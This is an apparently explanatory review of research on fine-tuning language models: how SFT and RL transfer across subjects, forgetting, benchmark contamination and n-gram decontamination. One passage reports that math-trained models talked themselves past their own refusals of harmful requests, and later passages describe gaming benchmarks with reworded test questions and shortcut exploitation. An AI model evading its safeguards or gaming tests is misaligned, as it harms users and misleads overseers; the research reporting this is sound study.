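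The team also checked which tokens in a tuned model's answer the base model would have ranked differently. In a short algebra puzzle about the weights of "treeks" and "squigs", there were 15 such tokens for the RL model and 390 for the long-reasoning SFT model. Both models found the correct answer, but the SFT model repeatedly expressed doubt about it and derived it again. Many of its changed tokens were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which it had learned to use from Qwen3-32B's solutions.

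The difference probably comes from the source of the training text. RL trains a model on its own answers, so it mostly makes some of the model's existing behaviour more common. SFT trains the model to imitate another writer token by token, including habits that don't affect whether the answer is correct. Some RL methods also penalise distance from the starting model, but Huan and colleagues switched this penalty off.

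Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested this explanation more directly. They trained each of four small assistants from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on instruction following, MMLU or an arithmetic game. They measured the average drop in score on tests outside the training task, including MATH and two safety tests. RL improved the target task without a noticeable average drop on the other tests. SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B sometimes raised the target score more, but it also lowered the other scores more. A lower learning rate reduced these drops, but the models then learned less of the target task.

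Removing the distance penalty from RL made little difference to forgetting in most cases, so the penalty was not what protected the models. SFT still caused forgetting when it used correct answers the model had written before training, but it caused much less when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. To limit forgetting, the training text therefore has to stay close to what the model would write at that point in its training.

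This result contradicts a common expectation about KL divergence. SFT reduces KL(target‖model), which penalises the model for giving low probability to anything the target contains, so it should preserve old behaviour well. RL reduces KL(model‖target), which allows the model to cover one part of the target and drop the rest. The Princeton team compared the two methods using bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, SFT did preserve more, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge by the time it had learned the new task, compared with 0.70 for RL. When the model had two bell curves, RL could move one to the new task and leave the other almost untouched, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. The researchers argue that a language model is more like the second case because it can do many different things.

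If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting point, that distance should predict forgetting under any training method. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, does predict it, most clearly in a small network that classifies images of digits as even or odd. The evidence for language models is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared the divergence with drops in IFEval and MATH scores for two assistants. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one training dataset, but on another the relationship was often reversed, at least for IFEval. Each correlation rests on only six cases, so neither direction is well established.

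Even if distance does predict forgetting, it explains only why a model keeps its old scores. It doesn't explain the 15-point gain on GPQA, because a model that never changed would forget nothing and still not improve.

### More training and more answers

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues. Later work disputes it as a general rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that SFT can transfer as well as RL if the training data is suitable. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that poor transfer may be due to unfavourable training conditions.

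Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied the length of training. They tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, the same base model that Huan and colleagues used, on 20,480 mathematics examples with long reasoning from Qwen3-32B. They trained for eight passes through the data, each taking 80 updates. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Updates | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
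|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Every score fell at first and later rose above its starting point. After 20 updates the model had learned to write at great length but not to reach a conclusion. Its GPQA answers averaged 23,300 tokens, and many probably reached the 32,768-token limit before finishing. It then learned to check its work and stop. With the same data and method, a tester would have reported severe forgetting after 20 updates and broad transfer after 640.

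Short training alone doesn't explain the loss on code that Huan and colleagues found, though. Their SFT ran for about 138 updates, with twice as many examples per update as Ren's, and by 160 updates Ren's model was well ahead of its base model on LiveCodeBench. Some other difference between the two studies must have contributed. Their evaluation protocols did differ, since they measured 60.4% and 77.8% on MATH-500 for the same base model.

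Training repeatedly on a smaller set of examples also helped more than training once on a larger set. With 640 small updates in both cases, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. The MATH-500 scores differed by only two points, so they again reflected little of the effect on GPQA.

### What the mathematics examples teach

Ren and colleagues varied the training examples but kept the base model and training settings the same, to find out which part of the data was responsible. One of their datasets used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5.

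| Training data | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning and final solution | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Mathematics, final solution only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

(The paper gives the base model's GPQA score as 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% in the other.)

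The version trained only on final solutions is a control for answer format, because its training examples had the same problems and the same form of final answer as those with long reasoning. It gained 4 points on GPQA, while the version trained on long reasoning gained 19. Most of that 19-point gain therefore came from the reasoning, not from a more readable answer format.

Training on Countdown raised GPQA scores by 9 points and MATH-500 scores by 14, although the game contains no chemistry or biology and almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. It cannot have taught the model the facts GPQA requires, so the model must have become better at using facts it already had. Ren and colleagues point to habits such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to use more tokens on each question, though the poor performance of early checkpoints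 shows that length alone is not enough.

Training on the human-written solutions instead lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score by 17 points, a larger loss than either of Huan's SFT versions had. These solutions covered the same problems as the other mathematics sets, but many were short and left out steps. Evidently, SFT on mathematics can raise or lower a coding score by 17 points.

The gains also depend on the size of the base model. With identical training, smaller Qwen3 models gained less, and the 1.7B version gained little or got worse on all the tests, including mathematics. Among the released models that Huan and colleagues compared, S1.1-7B fell from 32.9% to 10.7% on LiveCodeBench, while S1.1-32B rose from 49.0% to 58.2%. This may be because the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and smaller models have less of it.

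### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually give both methods the same problems, but RL produces several answers to each. Huan's RL run used 140 updates, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, for a total of about 1.1 million answers. The SFT versions were trained on about 70,000 examples.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to remove this difference between RL and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RL, which raised its average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT on about 15,000 correct answers, one per problem, matched RL on mathematics but scored lower on the other tests. The team then enlarged the SFT dataset to match the data RL had used. With about 39,000 correct answers, SFT came close to RL on the other tests, and it matched RL when they added about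 98,000 answers with wrong results.

Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers help because they still contain correct steps. The researchers also had another model label the methods in each solution, such as a particular algebraic technique, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods.

The best SFT mixture did better than RL, but 90% of the answers in it came from the RL-trained model, so part of what SFT learned was the result of RL. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

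The average over twelve tests also hides answers that the scoring program probably couldn't read. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and a version with SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. Random guessing would score far higher than 1.1% if the program could read the answers. Some of the measured difference in transfer between SFT and RL is therefore probably due to whether the models finished with a readable letter.

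Ren and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO on Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five tests of mathematics, code, science and knowledge. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. But the result does rule out the simple claim that RL transfers and SFT does not.

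### RL on mathematics without gains elsewhere

The largest test of RL on mathematics found much less transfer than Huan's experiment. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on over 50,000 mathematics problems. Scores on other mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GSM8K, rose steadily. Scores on HumanEval and the graduate-level SuperGPQA remained almost unchanged at every size. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, some of the larger models got worse.

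Tan and colleagues tested on all 164 HumanEval problems and 200 of SuperGPQA's questions, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points. But gains as large as the 11 and 15 points that Huan's RL model made on code and science should have been visible. The two studies used different tests and base models, and Huan's base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, may have had more unused ability for training to draw out. Tan's models could also write only 4,096 tokens per answer during training, a quarter of what Huan's could, so they had little opportunity to learn the long reasoning that carried over to other subjects in Ren's experiments.

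These flat HumanEval scores fit one half of Huan's account, that RL changes a model little and so preserves the abilities it already had. They don't fit the idea that RL on mathematics generally improves reasoning in other fields.

On-policy distillation gives further reason to separate the two. In this method, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answers, and a larger model (the teacher) provides a signal for every token. The student trains on its own text, as in RL, but learns from a teacher, as in SFT. Acikgoz and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics alone with three different teachers. The table gives averages over three runs after 260 updates.

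| Teacher | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | SciKnowEval, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 21.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.6% | 27.7% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.1% | 26.3% | 32.4% |

The smallest teacher produced the best mathematics score and the worst science scores. The 11-point difference on MATH-500 between the 8B and 14B teachers is much larger than chance would explain. On GPQA the difference is 6.6 points, or about 13 questions, and all three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The GPQA difference could reflect the form of the answers as easily as scientific ability. The physics scores differ in the same direction and by more, but the teachers were nearly equal on some other science tests.

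All three students trained on their own answers to the same mathematics problems. Training on its own text may protect a model from forgetting, but it evidently does not determine how far the training carries over to science. Imitating the teacher more closely does not guarantee a better score either. Averaged over the nine runs with this student, accuracy fell from 33.1% after 40 updates to 29.8% after 260, even though the student remained much closer to the teacher than at the start.

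### From code to mathematics

Transfer from code to mathematics works at least as well in the best-controlled comparison. Ren and colleagues replaced their mathematics examples with the same number of programming examples, again with long reasoning, and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same schedule. The mathematics column averages three runs, while the code column comes from one run.

| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code |
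|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 54.5% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.4% | 73.7% |

Training on code raised MATH-500 scores as much as training on mathematics did, and it raised GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores by almost the same amounts as mathematics training. The subject of the training examples mattered mostly on the harder tests in that subject. Code training led by 12 points on LiveCodeBench, and mathematics training led by 6 points on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

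MATH-500 may be too easy to show the difference between the two models, since both are close to the maximum score. The larger gap on AIME supports this. But this can't explain the matching gains on GPQA, because both models still got more than a third of its questions wrong. A shared benefit from learning to reason at length fits these results better than the idea that mathematics and code taught the models different things that happened to help equally with science.

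The code-trained model went through the same early dip. After 40 updates, its LiveCodeBench score had fallen from 37.5% to 16.2%, with answers averaging 29,300 tokens, while its MATH-500 score had already risen sharply to 89.9%. By the end of training, both scores were far above where they had started.

Other experiments with code data found almost no such transfer. MATH scores barely changed when the Olmo team added coding examples to the basic mix for OLMo 2, and they rose by at most 3 points when Djuhera and colleagues used preference training on pairs of programs. These experiments used older and weaker models, and pairs of finished programs don't show a long search for a solution. Ren's comparison of mathematics with and without the reasoning suggests that leaving it out matters, but the published experiments don't include the same comparison for code.

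Coding data with long reasoning can raise a strong base model's mathematics or science score, while a set of finished programs may improve only HumanEval scores.

Training can also transfer to unwanted behavior, which none of the six tests would reveal. Ren and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests before and after mathematics training. The base models often refused at once. After training with long reasoning, the models complied far more often, sometimes after concluding that the request was educational. This kind of self-justification appeared in 6% of responses from the 14B base model, 31% from the version trained only on final solutions, and 67% from the version trained on long reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to look for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

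### From English to other languages

MGSM should make transfer between languages unusually easy to measure, because its problems are the same in every language. If training on English solutions improves a model's arithmetic, its score should rise in every language, except where it misinterprets the questions.

During RLVR, the model that Raj and colleagues trained for English and eight Indian languages gained 6.8 points in English and 5.0 in the Indian languages. Its errors fell by about four fifths in English but by only a quarter in the Indian languages. If the errors in the Indian languages had been mostly arithmetic, they should have fallen by about as much as in English, so misread questions, faulty translations or unfamiliar digits are more likely causes. The experiment can't show how much English data alone would have achieved, because the model was multilingual from the start and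 the team didn't train a second version on English only.

Training a model to reason in the user's language can lower its accuracy somewhat, even on questions in that language. *TUDUM* describes a model whose score on Turkish MMLU fell by about three points after it was trained to reason in Turkish. Fine-tuning can change the language a model reasons in by default, whereas the original MGSM experiments changed it only through the prompt. In those experiments, switching from Telugu to English reasoning helped GPT-3 a little and made almost no difference to PaLM.

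Training that ignores language can have the opposite drawback. Raj's model improved on MGSM during the same training that made it switch to English on reading questions. Since MGSM scores don't depend on the language of the explanation, a higher score in Hindi or Swahili may only mean that the model is better at translating the question into English.

Multiple-choice tests in other languages are also hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues included C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, among their tests outside mathematics. RL on mathematics raised the score from 40.1% to 43.6%. Their SFT versions, trained on answers to the same mathematics problems, scored between 28.2% and 53.8%. When the share of those answers generated by Qwen3-14B rose from 50% to 70%, the score rose from 28.2% to 52.9%. This probably changed how often the model gave its answer in a form the scoring program could read,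 since changing the source of a fifth of the mathematics answers can hardly have taught it that much about Chinese school subjects.

The experiments by Huan, Ren and Tan did not include MGSM, so they leave open whether their gains would carry over to its ten languages. A clean test would start from one base model and tune three copies on the same problems:

1. English questions with English reasoning.
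2. Translated questions with English reasoning.
3. Translated questions with reasoning in the language of the question.

All three copies would then answer the MGSM problems in every language and in the original English. If the first copy improved as much in Thai as in English, better arithmetic would be enough to explain the Thai gain. If only the second and third improved in Thai, the model needed practice with Thai questions. Comparing those two would show how much reasoning in Thai raises or lowers scores, provided the tester also recorded the language of each explanation. With 250 problems per language, a difference of less than about five points in any one language would be hard to tell from chance.

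## How much of a gain comes from practice on the test?

A model's score can rise because its training prepared it for the test itself. The training data may contain the test's own questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. The model may also have practised the kind and format of question the test uses without seeing the actual questions, which is called training on the test task.

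MMLU's questions came from free websites, so contamination can occur if a model's training data includes the page from which a student copied a medical question, along with the answer. Training a model on 100,000 other multiple-choice questions with letters as answers is practice on the test task. For MATH, a forum thread that solves a test problem would be contamination, while the 7,500 official training problems are legitimate practice. The difference sometimes depends on the version of the test, because the 4,500 problems that Lightman and colleagues removed from the MATH test are fair practice only for MATH-500.

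Contamination helps only on the leaked questions. Suppose a share c of the questions leaked, the model would score p without the leak, and it has memorized the answers to a share m of the leaked questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Its score then rises by c × m × (1 − p). With c = 10%, m = 50% and p = 60%, the gain is 2 percentage points. Practice on the task can help on every question, and some of what the model learns may also be useful outside the test, so such practice isn't usually considered cheating.

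### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, the English source of MGSM's problems. They compared models from before November 2023 with newer ones, because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in base training at about that time. To allow for differences in computation, they fitted the formula

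score = g + a × max(0, log C − t) + θ × N.

Here g is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in base training, and t is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation.

The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. Afterwards the newer models were 0.5 points behind the older ones on MMLU, and the two groups were half a point apart on GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this practice than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already had a lot of it.

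The table shows the gap in percentage points between newer and older models on these and other tests, regardless of which group scored higher. "Separate scoring" is the cloze format.

| Test | Gap before equal practice | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC Challenge, separate scoring | 0.1 | – |
| MMLU, letters | 7.3 | 0.5 |
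| MMLU, separate scoring | 0.8 | – |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The ARC results are the best evidence that practice with the format mattered more than leaked questions. The newer models led by 12 points when they had to choose a letter, but the two groups were almost level on the same questions when the tester scored each answer separately. Fine-tuning on other questions removed most of the lead, and it could hardly have erased memorised answers. The lead therefore probably didn't come from a leaked copy that gave only the letter of each answer, although such a copy could in principle produce the same difference between the two scoring methods. The same comparison on MMLU suggests that the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more about the subjects.

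As another check, the team fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the leads of the newer models. Tuning both groups further on the same data reduced these gaps to 0.6 points. Among 36 instruction-tuned models, the gap between newer and older ones similarly shrank from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

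However, this method can't separate practice from learning. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach an older model mathematics as well as the style of GSM8K, and the lead would vanish either way. The method also assumes that the fine-tuning was long enough to prepare every model equally well. The small remaining gaps don't prove that the models are equal, either. In a related analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the part of the lead that practice doesn't explain, with standard errors of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. A real advantage of 5 points on GSM8K could therefore have gone unnoticed. The newest models in the study date from mid-2024, before developers began to release models that reason at length.

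### Does equal practice remove the gains from fine-tuning?

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* applies the same idea to models tuned for mathematics. Every model is first trained briefly by reinforcement learning with one solved example, then on the test's questions without their answers. In this second step, the model answers each question 32 times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its most common one.

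Before practice on the test, versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B that various groups had tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model in published results. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. On MATH-500, a version of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a tuned model built on it fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, narrowing the gap from 49 points to 6. The initial score of 0.6% was almost certainly due more to unreadable answers than to an inability to do mathematics.

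The paper concludes that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task and not from better reasoning. But the practice used to equalise the models was reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training that produced some of the tuned models. The result shows that a base model can catch up with very little outside information, though one or both models may still have learned to reason better. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model whose long reasoning they had imitated, kept their lead, so this kind of tuning seems to add something that brief practice doesn't.

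### Completing MATH-500 problems from memory

A model that has memorised a question can often complete it from its beginning alone. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question, about divisors.

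The table shows the share of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math 7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each problem's text. The model came out in 2024, and its completion rate dropped to zero on both of the 2025 tests, so it is very unlikely that the model was simply good at predicting how mathematics problems end. Its training data must have contained a large part of MATH-500.

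The leak makes MATH-500 a poor test of whether tuning this model improved its reasoning. The memorised solutions were already in the base model, so tuning could raise the score by making the model more likely to reproduce them. The leak does not mean that half of the model's score is false, because the model may be able to solve many of the problems whose solutions it memorised.

### Why did random rewards raise the score?

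In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that training with random rewards raised this Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21 points. Memorised solutions might explain the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

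Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to a side effect of GRPO, the training method. GRPO usually limits how far an update can move a token's probability, for example to 20% above or below its old value. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down, so within these limits the pushes cancel out on average. Outside them, only pushes back towards the old value take effect. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and is pulled back from both sides. A token at 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit has an effect and the average push is upwards. Random rewards would therefore strengthen what the model already considers very likely, including memorised answers.

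To test this explanation, the team generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on them, while random rewards produced no reliable gain. However, the new problems also differ from MATH in other ways. Each is a chain of 5 or 10 calculations, often with a long decimal as the answer, and the model is much less certain of its next token. According to the team's own account of GRPO, random rewards should help less on such problems even without any leak. Memory also doesn't explain part of the gain on MATH-500. The chat template had lowered the base model's score, and training largely restored it to its level without the template.

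*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account on the grounds that the problems it used for reinforcement learning don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This is a weak reply to Wu's evidence, which is about the test questions.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that contamination is not the whole explanation. They trained OLMo 2 7B with random rewards and tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, the training questions were random tokens below an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The model scored 20.5% before training, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23% at any point. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have drawn out something the model had already learned.

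The best run makes random rewards look more effective than they usually are, though. In another experiment, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The larger gains appeared only once the base model had entered the last part of its training, which uses more task-focused data. This suggests that practice on the test task can produce the random-reward effect without any leaked questions. For Qwen on MATH-500, both practice and leaked questions may have contributed.

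### Rewriting the MATH problems

A tester can also change the questions so that remembered answers no longer work. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 problems from MATH's hardest level. When Munjal and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, Kimi K2 scored 94.2% on MATH-500 but 76.3% on the hard version of the rewritten problems. Llama 3 70B scored 59.8% on the first and 22.2% on the second.

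These drops overstate the role of memory. MATH-500 includes problems from all five difficulty levels, while the rewritten ones all come from level 5, so even a model that had never seen MATH would do worse on them. The hard rewrites also tend to be more difficult than the problems they replace.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate memory from difficulty by writing two versions of each problem. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version needs a different one. In an invented example based on Tom's marbles, the simple version could add a white marble, which changes the answer from 7 to 11 but not the method. The hard version could ask for groups of three. The original method would count the all-yellow group and the groups of different colours, which gives 5. The correct answer is 8, because there are also three groups with exactly two yellow marbles.

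A model that remembers only the original answer should fail both versions, while one that has memorised the method should fail mainly the hard version. A model that finds the hard version too difficult should show the same pattern, so the team also read the wrong answers. They found models applying the original method without checking whether it still fitted. Memorised methods therefore cause some of the failures, but the size of the drop doesn't show how many.

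Llama 3 70B lost 38 points, while Kimi K2 lost only 18. Difficulty probably accounts for much of Llama's drop, since the smaller Llama 3.1 8B could complete hardly any MATH-500 problems from memory. However, larger models usually memorise more, so the 70B model may have memorised more of the test.

### How developers filter out test questions

Developers usually search their training data for test questions and remove what they find, a process called decontamination. The common method compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 8-grams and treated a test question as leaked if the 8-grams it shared with a training example covered half of the question.

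The invented question "A farmer has 12 cows, buys 5 more and then sells 3. How many cows does he have now?" has 19 tokens if each word or number counts as one. If a training example contains the same question with 15 cows instead of 12, the last 15 tokens, or 79% of the question, still match, so the filter removes the example. If all three numbers are different, the longest matching sequence is "How many cows does he have now", which has only seven tokens. The two questions share no 8-gram, so the example stays in the training data.

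A paraphrase such as "After buying five cows and selling three, how large is a herd that began with twelve?" also passes the filter, although it has the same answer. A German translation passes too. A lower threshold would catch some paraphrases but would also remove more harmless text that contains stock phrases.

In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, cites this work and adds that test questions can also leak through datasets that others derived from a benchmark.

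Some developers now add broader checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including MATH-500 and GSM8K, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Other filters allow a small overlap. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes the rule for Tülu 3, an earlier tuning recipe from the institute behind Olmo, which excludes a dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of the evaluation suite. Applied to single tests, a 2% limit would allow three leaked HumanEval problems or 280 leaked MMLU questions.

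Filtering the instruction data can't undo a leak of test questions into base training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last part of OLMo 2 1B's base training with thousands of inserted documents and compared the result with the original run. Training once on a new document made it only about 2% more probable per token, on average. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. After all three stages of instruction tuning (SFT, DPO and RLVR), 89% of the average effect remained. The documents were not test questions and the model was small, but the results suggest that a test copied on many websites is a much greater problem than one that leaked once, and that instruction tuning does little to remove the traces.

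### Leaks in HumanEval, MMLU, GPQA and MGSM

HumanEval's problems were new in 2021, but they have been public since then, and many people have copied them. Yang and colleagues found that 8 to 18% of the problems overlapped with two large public training collections, RedPajama and StarCoder's data. They also found test problems in synthetic data written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so training on another model's answers can also leak the test. Suppose 18% of the problems, or about 30, had leaked to a model that would otherwise score 60%. If it remembered half of the leaked problems it would otherwise fail, its score would rise by 3.6 points. That is less than the standard error of a single HumanEval score, so a leak of this size would be very difficult to detect from the total score alone.

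MMLU provides some evidence that leaked questions can affect scores less than their presence in the training data suggests. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a new 7-billion-parameter model scored no lower on MMLU when it was trained without text that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question together with one of its options. The search would have missed reworded questions, and a larger model might remember more. Still, the result is consistent with the finding of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that practice with multiple-choice questions explains most of the newer models' lead. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, Chung and colleagues at Google kept MMLU out of their instruction data and also removed 44 related tasks to guard against this kind of practice.

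GPQA is better protected from leaks because its questions were new and users need permission to download them. But newer models' small lead on it disappeared after practice on other multiple-choice questions. Restricting access to a test can reduce leaks, but developers can still train a model on other questions in the same format.

A leak of the English originals in GSM8K is enough to inflate MGSM scores, because the answers don't change in translation. A model that has memorised the English version of a problem only has to recognise the story in Thai to give the right number, and a filter that searches for the Thai text would not find the English version. Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests in 2024 partly because of signs of contamination, and named GSM8K as one of the tests that some instruction datasets included. Its statement covered very similar data as well as the test questions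 themselves, so it doesn't show how many of MGSM's problems leaked.

Outsiders usually can't settle such questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most developers publish no figures on overlap and don't give others access to the training data.

### How unequal practice pulls the six scores apart

The amount of public practice material differs greatly between the six tests.

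| Test | Public practice material |
|---|---|
| MMLU | About 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, distributed with MMLU |
| ARC | Official training questions, over 1,000 for each of the two sets |
| MATH | 7,500 official training problems and many synthetic ones |
| MGSM | About 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, in English |
| HumanEval | No official training set, but many collections of short programming tasks |
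| GPQA | No official training set, and few public questions of the same kind |

Suppose a developer tunes a model on all of this material. Its MATH and MGSM scores may rise a lot because the practice problems closely resemble the test problems. Its GPQA score will probably rise less, because the model gets practice with the format but little with graduate-level science. The difference would come mainly from the available practice, but a reader could conclude that the model improved at mathematics and not at science.

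Dominguez-Olmedo's team found this pattern in real models. Newer models led older ones by 19.1 points on GSM8K but by only 1.4 on GPQA, and after equal practice both leads were close to zero. But the raw figures exaggerate the contrast, because all the base models scored low on GPQA. The lead was 25.0% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores on GSM8K, 15.3% on MMLU and 14.5% on GPQA.

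Some models can get more practice than others during base training, even if developers remove every test question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to questions in the tests' training sets. Models trained on the highest-ranked documents did very well on those tests, but their broader abilities were weaker. The method can't target GPQA as directly because GPQA has no training set to compare documents with.

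Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much more tests agree on the ranking of models when every model gets the same practice. They fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 tests, including ARC and GSM8K, and compared the resulting rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two tests ranked an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the practice and 12% after it.

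Practice also brought base models and their instruction-tuned versions closer together in the rankings. On NQ-Open, a test of short factual answers, Gemma 2 9B originally ranked 1st and its tuned version 17th. After both trained on the same NQ-Open questions, they ranked 1st and 2nd. Qwen2.5 14B and its tuned version moved from 2nd and 24th place to 3rd and 4th. The tuned versions evidently hadn't lost the knowledge the test required, or they regained it very quickly.
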